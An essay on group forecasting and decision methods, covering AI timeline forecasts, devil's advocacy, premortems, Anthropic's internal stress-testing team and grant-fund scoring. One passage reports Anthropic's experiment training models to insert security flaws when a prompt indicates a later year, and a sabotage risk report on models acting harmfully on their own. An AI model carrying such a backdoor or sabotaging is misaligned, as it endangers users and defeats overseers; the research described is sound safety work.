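The panel chose six winners from 135 submissions. Two-thirds of the judging depended on how far an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, but *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) gave no new credences. When a reader asked how far the judges' beliefs had moved, Schukraft replied that the winning entries, which were mostly sceptical of AI risk, hadn't collectively moved their views "a ton".

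Readers can't tell from this whether one judge went from 40% to 20% or no judge's credence changed. The organizers could have asked each judge to record a credence before and after reading each finalist's essay, then published the changes anonymously. That would have taken a few minutes per essay and shown which arguments had persuaded anyone. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its persuasion tournament, which had recorded forecasts at every stage.

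### Two forecasters with separate medians

Kokotajlo and Lifland work closely together but publish separate medians for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces their forecasts back to 2018. Its table starts when they began drafting the AI 2027 scenario.

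| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |

When they published *AI 2027*, neither man's median was 2027. The gap between their medians had narrowed by eight years, and Lifland's shifts accounted for seven of those years, the same share as Ines's. He attributes his shift from 2038 to 2035 at least partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. His later shifts followed benchmark results and the output of the team's forecasting model. Kokotajlo moved by a year, mainly because he accepted an argument that Lifland was developing with Nikola Jurkovic.

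Some of these explanations are from memory, and Lifland writes more than once that he has forgotten exactly why he changed his mind. Recording a sentence of reasoning with each number would help, because hindsight can distort memories of reasons too.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected AI to automate coding sooner than they had three months earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They were responding largely to the same measurements from METR, so the two shifts together are little more informative than one would have been alone.

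Each author now chooses his own parameters for a shared model and then adjusts its output. For the August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reports that they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland first saw the output of a simplified version. But Kokotajlo set one parameter partly by deferring to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, so anyone who averages Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's counts some of Lifland's opinion twice. Aaron's average of his own forecast and Max's had the same problem.

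Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of predicting when AI will automate coding "independently" gave him almost the same date. The methods extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers, from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the tasks AI can complete. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he guessed the parameters for all three and they feed into the same larger model, so any general bias towards early dates would affect them all.

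The team also grades its old predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%.

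The 65% depends on how the authors combined the predictions. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less central. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. An event the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would come in late 2027 at 65% of the predicted pace, and in spring 2027 at 84%. The authors explain their choice and it is reasonable, but they could have avoided suspicion by specifying the method when they published the predictions.

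In August 2026 they put the pace at 70–90%. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up.

The Brier score isn't useful for a median date alone, because a median of 2030 amounts to a 50% forecast that the event will happen by then, which scores 0.25 either way. Readers need probabilities for particular dates, which the authors also publish. For example, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% for automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. If it happens by then, he will score 0.16 and the model 0.09. If it doesn't, he will score 0.36 and the model 0.49.

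Even that comparison may never take place, because the authors now forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down and 2030 passes without automated coding, there will be no agreed way to score the forecast.

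## Assigning someone to argue against the group

A group that has to decide this month can't wait for scores, but it can have someone attack its reasoning. An assigned critic is a person or team whose job is to argue against a belief or plan, whether or not they agree with it. The role is also called devil's advocate or red team. At AI companies, "red team" usually means testers who attack a model to make it misbehave, but here it means critics of a group's beliefs or plans.

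Assigning someone to argue against the group makes disagreeing less socially risky. An employee who tells her director that his favourite project will fail may seem disloyal, but if he asked her to make the case against it, she is only doing her job. This helps against conformity, where people hide doubts they already have. It helps much less against anchoring or a cascade, because the critic has usually heard the group's view before she starts, so she can raise objections but can't give an independent estimate.

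Treating the critic's assigned argument as her own estimate can distort the group's average. Suppose eight people put a project's chance of success at 70% on average, and the critic, arguing her assigned side, says 10%. If the organizer counts her figure as a ninth estimate, the average falls to about 63%, although nobody has learned anything about the project. If the critic wrote down her own estimate before she got the role, the organizer should use that one.

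Suppose an organization plans to build a laboratory for testing AI models. Objections could reach it in several ways.

| Form | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devil's advocacy | A person or subgroup attacks the plan without having to offer another | "The budget leaves out most of the computing costs" |
| Dialectical inquiry | A second side builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate | "Good engineers won't move here, so we should pay universities to run the tests" |
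| Premortem | Everyone imagines that the plan has failed and writes down why | "The laboratory closed because AI companies refused it access" |
| Genuine dissent | Someone who disagrees with the plan says so | An engineer believes the laboratory is a mistake and argues against it |

A manager can schedule the first three. She can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, though she can look for people who do.

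### Structured conflict in business planning

Most of the early experiments on assigned critics concerned business strategy. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students work on a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or a discussion aimed at consensus. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to keep working together, which may explain why managers don't use the other two methods more often.

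*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared groups' work with that of their individual members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members did on average, while consensus groups did not. This test is easier than the one in most Delphi experiments. Four business plans can't be averaged as four estimates can, so the groups had to beat only the typical member's work.

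*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied the three methods over time with fast-advancing middle managers who had experience of real planning.

Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to plan. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left players better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus, and players were more satisfied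 with it.

Charles Schwenk tried to resolve such conflicts in a 1990 meta-analysis. He found that devil's advocacy improved decisions compared with an "expert" approach, in which people receive one recommendation and no criticism of it. Dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage over the expert approach. That is a reason to try devil's advocacy first, since it is also simpler, but unchallenged advice is a weak baseline. An organization that already collects blind estimates would want to know how much a critic adds to them, which comparisons with a lone expert or a consensus meeting don't measure.

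### Sincere and role-played dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, had doubted for years that a devil's advocate could replace a real dissenter. She and her colleagues published two experiments on the question in 2001, and she describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, participants sat in fours, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing from eight bands from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had pre-programmed every message participants received. Some participants saw the other three agree with them. Others saw one person argue for a high award, either as his own opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

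Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position.

The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if people knew she meant it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice of the experimenters typing the same objections in every group. Participants believed one of four things about her:

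- She disagreed with them, and nobody had asked her to.
- She was playing devil's advocate, and they didn't know her real opinion.
- She was playing devil's advocate but really agreed with them.
- She was playing devil's advocate and also believed what she argued.

Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Those who thought the dissenter was speaking only for herself came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who heard a devil's advocate. The three versions of the devil's advocate did not differ on any measure, even though in one of them she was known to believe the argument the experimenter had asked her to make.

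Nemeth suggests that role-players show no courage, and that people engage with them differently because they can't persuade someone who is playing a part. Nemeth's "sincere" dissenters were also following scripts, so the effect must have come from what participants believed about them. An organization could therefore lose some of the benefit of a real disagreement just by labelling it an exercise.

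Neither experiment measured whether people reached better decisions. Thinking about both sides and finding more solutions should help, but a jury can consider both sides of a case equally and still award the wrong amount.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied real disagreement among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations. They asked each person which option they preferred, then formed groups of three. In some groups all three preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured.

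Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence partly explained the difference, since people who are sure of a choice have less reason to look for evidence against it. The result is useful because the participants worked in real organizations and the dissenters weren't following a script. The effective sample is smaller than 201, though, because the participants worked in 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations.

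Real and assigned dissent may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. The aim was to reduce escalation, the tendency to persist with or put more into a losing course of action. Escalation fell when group members had disagreed from the start and the group also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the minority felt permitted to keep arguing because someone had been assigned to dissent.

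Blind first estimates make it easy to find a real dissenter, because the organizer can invite whoever gave the outlying answer to explain it. Nemeth's evidence suggests that the organizer should ask for that person's own reasons and avoid calling them the devil's advocate.

Sometimes nobody disagrees. In a hidden profile, for example, all the members may favour the worse option because each knows only some of the facts. An assigned critic is then better than no critic, especially if she can ask each member what they know. An outsider is probably better still, because he may sincerely disagree and is more likely to have different sources.

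### Why a critic can make the group more confident

Nemeth's first experiment suggests that an assigned critic can backfire by leading people to silently answer the objections and come away with more arguments for what they already believed. A group can also become more confident if it wrongly treats a critic's failure as evidence that the group is right.

Suppose a group thinks there is a 30% chance that its plan has a fatal flaw. A colleague who has studied the plan objects without being asked. If she would object to 60% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones, her objection should raise the group's estimate to 56%, even before she gives her reasons. An assigned critic objects to every plan, so only the content of the critic's objections can change the estimate.

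Suppose the assigned critic looks hard for a fatal flaw and finds none. If she would have caught half of all fatally flawed plans, the group should lower its estimate of the chance that this plan is fatally flawed from 30% to about 18%. But if she had only ten minutes and would have caught one in ten, the estimate should fall only to 28%. A group that treats her brief effort as a thorough search will be much too confident in the plan.

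The organizer can reduce this risk by telling the group how long the critic worked, what she was allowed to see and what she couldn't check, because "our red team found no serious problems" could describe a thorough search or a cursory one.

### The premortem

In a premortem, every member of the team criticizes the plan. Collins's *The premortem* summarizes the version that psychologist Gary Klein published in 2007. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. They take turns sharing one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

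This protects independence better than devil's advocacy, because everyone writes before hearing anyone else's objections. But they have already heard the plan and probably know who likes it. Having the project manager read his list first also seems unwise, because a member who has written "the manager's schedule is impossible" may skip that line after hearing him blame the suppliers. The leader could avoid this by collecting the lists and reading them out without names.

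Klein gives an example from a military project to develop software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein supported the method with a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for it by 30%. Collins points out that the experiment showed only that people gave about 30% more reasons. The researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were, and a longer list may just contain more bad ones.

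In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu pandemic, each using one of five methods. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, reduced confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The study doesn't show whether the students' confidence became more accurate, because that depends on how well the plan would have worked.

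In the most useful test, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted those that scored above 70 on both as "quality" risks.

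The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and suggested more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had found the serious problems that surprised the original project team. The premortem teams did better at this too.

With teams of that size, each method can have had only about ten teams. The premortem also differs from ordinary brainstorming both in asking people to imagine failure and in having them write alone first. If writing alone produced most of the benefit, a team could get it by having members list their concerns before seeing anyone else's. Veinott (2020) notes that researchers have run few controlled, randomized experiments on ways of evaluating plans. The premortem is still worth trying because it is quick, but it would be a mistake to quote the 30% figure as a gain in accuracy.

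### Anthropic's internal critics

Anthropic has had a permanent team of critics since early 2024. The Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for ways the company's plans for keeping AI systems safe could fail, including flaws in its tests and public commitments.

Hubinger (2024), in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, describes the team he leads as a "second line of defense". Other staff test the models, build safeguards and write reports on both, and his team then looks for flaws in their work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires this kind of internal feedback, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions, so the team can warn the company about a release but cannot stop it.

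The team also runs experiments. In one, it trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year, then showed that standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Colleagues can examine the results of such an experiment themselves, regardless of who assigned the critic or what she believes. The results are harder to dismiss than an objection in a meeting, although they show only that a failure is possible, not how likely it is.

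In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial run of the kind of risk report it expected to need for more capable models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's deployed models taking harmful actions of their own that contributed to a catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger reviewed the report for the Stress-Testing team, and METR, the nonprofit that later reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, reviewed it from outside the company.

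Both sets of reviewers saw evidence that the public didn't, and both agreed with the company's assessment of the risk while doubting some of its arguments and evidence. Their agreement is better evidence than a devil's advocate's objection, because they were free to accept or reject the conclusion. But both had worked with the people who wrote the report through several rounds of revision, so they were partly judging a text they had helped to improve.

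Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of how a model might cause harm. This work also supported changes in training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They don't separate what the reviewers contributed from what they noticed themselves while writing, and they say that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the remaining disagreements.

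No release depended on the result, because Opus 4 had been on sale since May and, according to Anthropic (2025), had not crossed the threshold that would have made such a report necessary. The trial shows that the company would change its methods in response to criticism, but not whether it would delay a model.

The two reviews also weren't fully independent of each other, because Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the internal review (METR, 2025). The same thing happened when METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared the Stress-Testing team's draft, along with five passages missing from the public version, and responded to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

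Sharing the draft makes sense if the aim is to find as many problems as possible, since METR can start from what the internal team has found. But it makes METR's agreement weaker evidence that the internal team was right. METR could keep most of both benefits by writing down its own risk estimate and main reasons before reading the draft.

Outsiders can't read the redacted passages, which Anthropic removes because they could help someone misuse a model or because they are commercially sensitive. In its risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the Stress-Testing team and its technical employees more broadly could read them. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added that it would ask all reviewers, internal and external, whether the redactions were appropriate. This gives readers some protection against a company hiding an awkward fact as a trade secret, but only if the reviewers'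 answers are public. To judge how much the critics changed the report, readers would also need to see their comments on the first draft.

### Inviting criticism from colleagues and strangers

GiveWell has had its own researchers red-team its recommendations. A researcher on staff can ask whoever built a cost-effectiveness model why they chose a particular number, and she knows where the evidence is weak. But she probably shares the organization's assumptions about what counts as good evidence, so she is more likely to catch an error in the model than to question whether it is the right kind of model.

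A group can also invite criticism from anyone, including strangers. In 2022, the organizers of a criticism and red-teaming contest on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for critiques of the movement's ideas and organizations. They received 341 entries and awarded about $120,000 to 31 of them. One of the top prizes went to a review of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, and another to a review of a well-known method for forecasting when AI will transform the world.

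These critics chose their own targets, usually after reading what the target had published, and nobody assigned them a position, so many were probably sincere dissenters. Their entries weren't blind, and people with no time to write an essay for an uncertain prize didn't take part. The contest could also miss problems visible only in an organization's private files.

The judges rewarded good criticism whether or not the organization it was aimed at agreed, so we can't tell from the list of winners whether any funder changed a grant. To find that out, the organizers would have had to ask the organizations a year later what each had done differently.

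## Scoring grants and averaging the scores

Usually a handful of people read and score each grant application, with no one assigned to critique it, and the funder pays for the applications with the highest average scores. If reviewers see others' opinions before scoring, the average may mostly repeat one person's judgment instead of combining several.

The Long-Term Future Fund made its decisions this way for years. It gave small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects, to reduce catastrophic risks such as those from AI and pandemics. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. Its managers announced in 2026 that they were closing it, but some planned to keep making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which scores applications in much the same way.

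### From −5 to +5

The fund assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. A score of 0 meant the grant would have no impact. Other managers could then add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold.

An average reflects how strongly people feel, which a show of hands doesn't. If five managers score an application 5, 4, 2, 2 and 2, the average is 3.0 and it passes a threshold of 2.9, although three of the five scored it below that. In a question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), one respondent called this mechanism "near-optimal" because an excited minority could get a grant through if nobody else was strongly against it. That suits a fund that expects many grants to fail and hopes a few will succeed spectacularly.

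The threshold was 2.5 in late 2020, 2.0 shortly before November 2022, 2.5 again until July 2023, and 2.9 that August, when donations were unusually low and applications unusually good. In 2023, the fund estimated that over six months it would need about $5 million to fund everything above 2.5 and $7.5 million to fund everything above 2.0. Grants scoring between 2.0 and 2.5 would therefore cost about $2.5 million, so anything that shifted the averages by a few tenths could redirect a lot of money.

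The scores were rough. Managers mostly tried to judge how likely an application was to reach the threshold, and took less care over ones that seemed clearly above or below it. This saves time when one person decides alone, but an average includes the careless scores too. Suppose three managers each give 2.3 after careful thought, and a fourth, who thinks the application is obviously good, writes 5 without considering whether she means 3.5. If the threshold is 2.9, her 5 gets the application funded with an average of 2.98, while a 3.5 would have left it unfunded at 2.6.

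### What the other managers saw

The investigator wrote a short summary of her thinking and gave her score, and then other managers voted. It is unclear from the Long-Term Future Fund's descriptions of this process whether they could see her score when they chose theirs. The best available guide is *Our grantmaking process* by the ARM Fund, which uses the same scale, has a threshold of about 2.5 to 3 and involves some of the same people. The ARM Fund invites its other managers to read the investigator's assessment as well as the application before they score.

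It doesn't specify whether the assessment includes the score, but leaving it out would make little difference, because readers can roughly infer the score from a summary that calls the applicant exceptional and the budget modest. The later scores therefore lack procedural independence, and the Long-Term Future Fund's probably did too.

The fund's managers may have been able to see one another's votes in an earlier round, the first of 2019, when the fund recommended $923,150 in grants. It described its method afterwards as "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion", but one of the managers explained that they entered their votes in a common spreadsheet, where each could also suggest an amount. Unless the spreadsheet hid the other columns, whoever voted last could see everyone else's votes, and "independent" can only have meant that each manager cast a separate vote.

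Some votes in that round also rested on the opinions of people outside the fund. One manager doubted the research direction behind a grant he recommended. He wrote that he would not have recommended it, or at least not such a large amount, without the enthusiasm of researchers he trusted. This was a sensible all-things-considered belief for someone with little time to study the subject. But averaging such beliefs causes the same problem as averaging Aaron and Max's weather forecasts. If two managers consult the same researcher, the average counts her opinion twice.

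By 2023, only one of the fund's managers looked at most applications by default, according to its outgoing chair, who gave them a second look herself. The fund had made 34 grants in 2020 and was now making several times as many, with managers who typically worked 3 to 10 hours a week. The chair thought it had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". For many applications, there can have been few scores to average, so anchoring could have had little effect. A funder worried about scorers influencing one another should first check how often more than one person scores an application.

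A former manager decided not to return to the fund because she had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with relatively little supervision. No scoring rule could fix this problem, because managers from the same circle may hear the same praise of an applicant from the same friends. Their scores would then lack source independence even if each manager scored alone.

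### An investigator who gives 4

Suppose four managers score an application. The investigator gives it 4. The other three would give it 2, 2 and 1 if they saw only the facts, but they read her enthusiastic assessment first, and each moves 40% of the way towards her score.

| | Investigator | Second manager | Third manager | Fourth manager | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring blind | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
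| After reading her verdict | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.95 |

With a threshold of 2.9, the application fails in the first row and passes in the second. The other three managers still score it below the threshold, so none of them would feel that the investigator had talked them into anything. Her opinion officially counts for 25% of the average, but in practice it counts for 55%, with 25% coming directly from her own score and another 30% through the other three scores (¾ × 40%).

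The 40% is an assumption, but the result doesn't require an implausible amount of influence. A move of 38% would be enough to pass at 2.9, and 15% would be enough at 2.5.

The same thing happens in reverse when the investigator is unimpressed. If she gives 1 and the others would have given 4, 4 and 3, the blind average is 3.0 and the application passes. If the others each move their scores 40% of the way towards hers, the average falls to 2.2. This mistake is harder to discover, because a grant that goes badly may embarrass the fund later, whereas a good project that it turned down usually disappears.

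Optional scoring also distorts the average. If the manager who would have given 1 is busy that week, the blind average of the remaining three scores rises to 2.67 without anyone changing their mind. Managers probably also choose to score applications that interest them, so absences may not be random. Visible scores also allow tactical voting. A manager who thinks an application deserves 3, and sees scores of 4, 2 and 2, can work out that giving it a 3 would bring the average to 2.75, while a 4 would bring it to 3.0. There is no sign that anyone at either fund did this, but blind scoring would make it much harder.

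All this assumes the other managers changed their scores only because of the investigator's opinion. If they changed them because she had phoned two referees and learned that the applicant had already built half the tool, 2.95 may be the better number. Someone looking only at the four scores can't tell which happened.

### Why one person goes first

Investigating an application takes much longer than scoring it. The investigator may interview the applicant, read earlier work, contact referees and consult an expert. One manager estimated in 2019 that properly vetting a stranger with an ambitious plan took at least an extra 5 hours and often 10. At 5 hours each, 878 applications would take about 4,400 hours, or nine managers working ten hours a week all year. If four managers separately investigated every application, it would take about 17,600 hours. These totals are too high because many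 applications are easy to reject, but four separate investigations would still take four times as many hours as one.

They would also annoy referees, who would soon stop answering if four managers asked them the same questions. Applicants would wait longer too, and the fund was already slow, with an average response time of 54 days by 2023.

Scores based only on the application form wouldn't be much better either. Managers who haven't heard what the referees said are independent of the investigator mainly in that they know less than she does. As in a hidden profile, a manager who doesn't know that the applicant's last project collapsed would make the average worse, however independent her score was.

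It therefore makes sense to have a dedicated investigator and to let everyone else read what she found, but they can use her evidence without knowing her conclusion.

### Sharing the facts without the score

The investigator could split her write-up into two parts. The first would contain the application, the budget, interview notes, each referee's comments in their own words, and a list of things she couldn't check. The second would contain her score and her argument for it. The other managers would read the first part, enter their scores on a form that hides everyone else's, and only then see the second part and all the scores.

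If the blind average is far from the threshold, the fund can decide immediately. If it is close, or if the scores are far apart, the managers can discuss the application and then each enter a second private score. In the example, the fourth manager would explain what worried her because she scored the application 1 while another manager scored it 4. Under the sequential method, the others would see her score as 2.2, which looks like mild disagreement. The fund would base its decision on the second scores and keep the first ones on record.

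EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, also has an animal welfare fund that has used part of this method. Its managers read the conclusions of a primary and a secondary reviewer, scored the applications, and then mainly discussed those near the threshold. Saving discussion for close cases is a good use of time, but an application could look like an easy case simply because the other managers had read the reviewers' conclusions before scoring and followed them.

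Investigators can never completely separate facts from verdicts. An investigator who likes an applicant may ask friendlier questions, quote the most favorable sentence from each referee and stop looking once she is satisfied. Quoting referees in full helps, and so does asking every investigator to list the strongest evidence on each side. Explicit calculations also help, because a colleague can replace one assumption and see how the result changes. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) includes a guess, in an answer to a reader, that managers made such calculations for only 5–20% of grants, so most assessments must have relied on judgments that are harder to examine one assumption at a time.

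The method also withholds useful information, because after an hour's conversation the investigator may have a well-founded impression of the applicant that she can't reduce to a list of facts. If the fund thinks this impression deserves extra weight, it can openly give her score more weight. With 40% for the investigator and 20% for each of the others, the example's blind scores average 2.6, which is still below 2.9. To reach 2.95, the fund would have to give her 55%. It might decide that this is right for someone who did all the work, but it would then have chosen her weight itself and could change it if investigators turned out to be too generous.

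### Reviewers who see other reviewers' scores

Scientific funders have let researchers experiment on their reviewers, which AI safety grantmakers rarely do. In *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 early-stage research proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal alone. The reviewer then saw invented scores, presented as coming from other, anonymous reviewers, and could revise the original score.

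Reviewers often changed their scores in response to invented ones, even though they were experts on the subject, were anonymous, and never met. The invented scores contained no real information about the proposals and came with no arguments.

Female reviewers changed their scores 13% more often than male reviewers, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than everyone else. If the same were true of a real panel, its revised average would lean towards the scores of its most eminent members. That would be fine if they were better judges of proposals, but the experiment gives no reason to think so, and in DellaVigna and Pope's study the more highly cited experts predicted results no better than the others.

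Lane and colleagues (2022) looked at the direction of the changes in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, which covers two field experiments with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Evaluators lowered their scores by more after seeing harsher ones than they raised them after seeing kinder ones. Their written explanations suggest why. Those who had seen lower scores tended to go looking for weaknesses in the proposal, while those who had seen similar or higher scores wrote more about things like confidence in their own judgment. (The two papers share authors and apparently some of their data, so they shouldn't count as fully separate confirmations.)

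This asymmetry means the Long-Term Future Fund should have worried most about rejecting good applications. Suppose managers move 20% of the way towards a higher score and 40% of the way towards a lower one. The investigator who gives 4 then raises the average only from 2.25 to 2.6, which isn't enough for a grant, while the investigator who gives 1 lowers a good application's average from 3.0 to 2.2. Showing managers the first score would then mostly block grants, including the unusual ones that a fund willing to accept failures is supposed to find.

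These reviewers had all given their own scores before they saw anyone else's, whereas the ARM Fund's managers read the investigator's assessment first. The experiments show that experts respond to other people's scores, but not how much managers' scores shift when they haven't first formed their own view. They also don't show whether the revised scores were worse, because any change in response to invented scores is noise, while a real colleague's low score may point to a real flaw.

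### Agreement within a panel and between panels

Panel members usually agree more after discussing applications, and organizers tend to take this as a sign that the scores have become more reliable. To check this, a funder needs at least two panels that judge the same applications without contact with each other, because what matters to an applicant is whether another panel would have made the same decision.

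One of the two kinds of agreement can occur without the other. In an invented example, two panels score the same proposal from 1 to 6, where 6 is the best.

| | Panel A | Panel B | Gap between the averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion | 2, 3, 5, 6 (average 4) | 2, 3, 5, 6 (average 4) | 0 |
| After discussion | 3, 3, 3, 4 (average 3.25) | 5, 5, 5, 6 (average 5.25) | 2 |

Each panel's scores started with a range of four points and finished with a range of one, so the members of both would think they had resolved their differences. Perhaps a critic spoke first in Panel A and an admirer in Panel B. The proposal's outcome now depends on which panel reviewed it, which wasn't true before the discussions. A funder with only one panel would see the narrower range but not the gap between the panels.

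In *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier and colleagues recruited experienced US National Institutes of Health reviewers and formed four panels that closely imitated real ones. Each panel discussed and scored the same pool of applications. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more with one another, but the panels agreed less with each other.

Pier and her co-authors used video recordings to trace part of this to conversations about what the scores mean. A reviewer might tell a colleague that his comments sound harsher than his score, and the colleague then adjusts the score. Each panel develops its own standard for a good score, and nothing keeps these standards consistent across panels. A fund could reduce this particular problem by writing down in advance what a 2 or a 4 means, with examples of past grants at each level.

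Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) compared panel discussion with simple averaging of reviewers' scores in *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*. They randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 proposals. In each panel, two reviewers scored each proposal on a six-point scale, and the panel then discussed it and gave a final score. The researchers measured agreement between the panels with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

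Kappa was 0.23 both for the scores the panels gave after discussion and for the averages of the two reviewers' original scores. The panels' final scores differed by two points or more for 26% of proposals, compared with 14% for the averages. Averaging pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which may explain part of that difference. The estimates of kappa are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.39 for the discussed scores, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit or harm from discussion. Still, the meetings took 30 experts' time and had no visible effect on whether the two panels agreed.

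The two studies suggest that a funder who wants more consistent decisions should prioritize additional separate reviews over meetings when allocating reviewers' time. This fits the results from Buenos Aires, where discussion beat simple averaging only when Navajas and his colleagues combined several groups. Discussion may still help in other ways, such as catching a factual error or giving applicants better feedback.

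Two panels that agree on a grant may still share an error, such as overrating projects from famous universities. Their agreement shows only that the decision didn't depend on which panel made it. To find out whether the decision was good, someone has to look at what the grant achieved.

The Long-Term Future Fund usually assigned each application to a single investigator instead of a panel, so its applicants' results also depended on which reviewer they happened to get. A fund like this could measure the problem by picking 20 applications at random and giving each one to a second investigator who doesn't know what the first one found or thought. At 5 to 10 hours per application, this would take only 100 to 200 hours. If the pairs of scores mostly fell on the same side of the funding threshold, the fund could reasonably keep using one investigator. If they often fell on opposite sides, it would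 know that its main problem wasn't how the later managers scored.

### The fund's closure

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers closed the fund in 2026 because they had other work that seemed more valuable, and because more funders now made the kinds of grants that few others had offered in 2017. Some of the grants that most excited the announcement's author also created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund. The managers did not cite poor scoring as a reason for closing it.

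The managers planned to direct about $2.8 million of the remaining money themselves. They intended to send most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the S-process, in which each evaluator's own valuations guide where the money goes, without a group vote. About $0.9 million more would go to a successor with new managers. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes this successor as an early-stage funder whose grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000.

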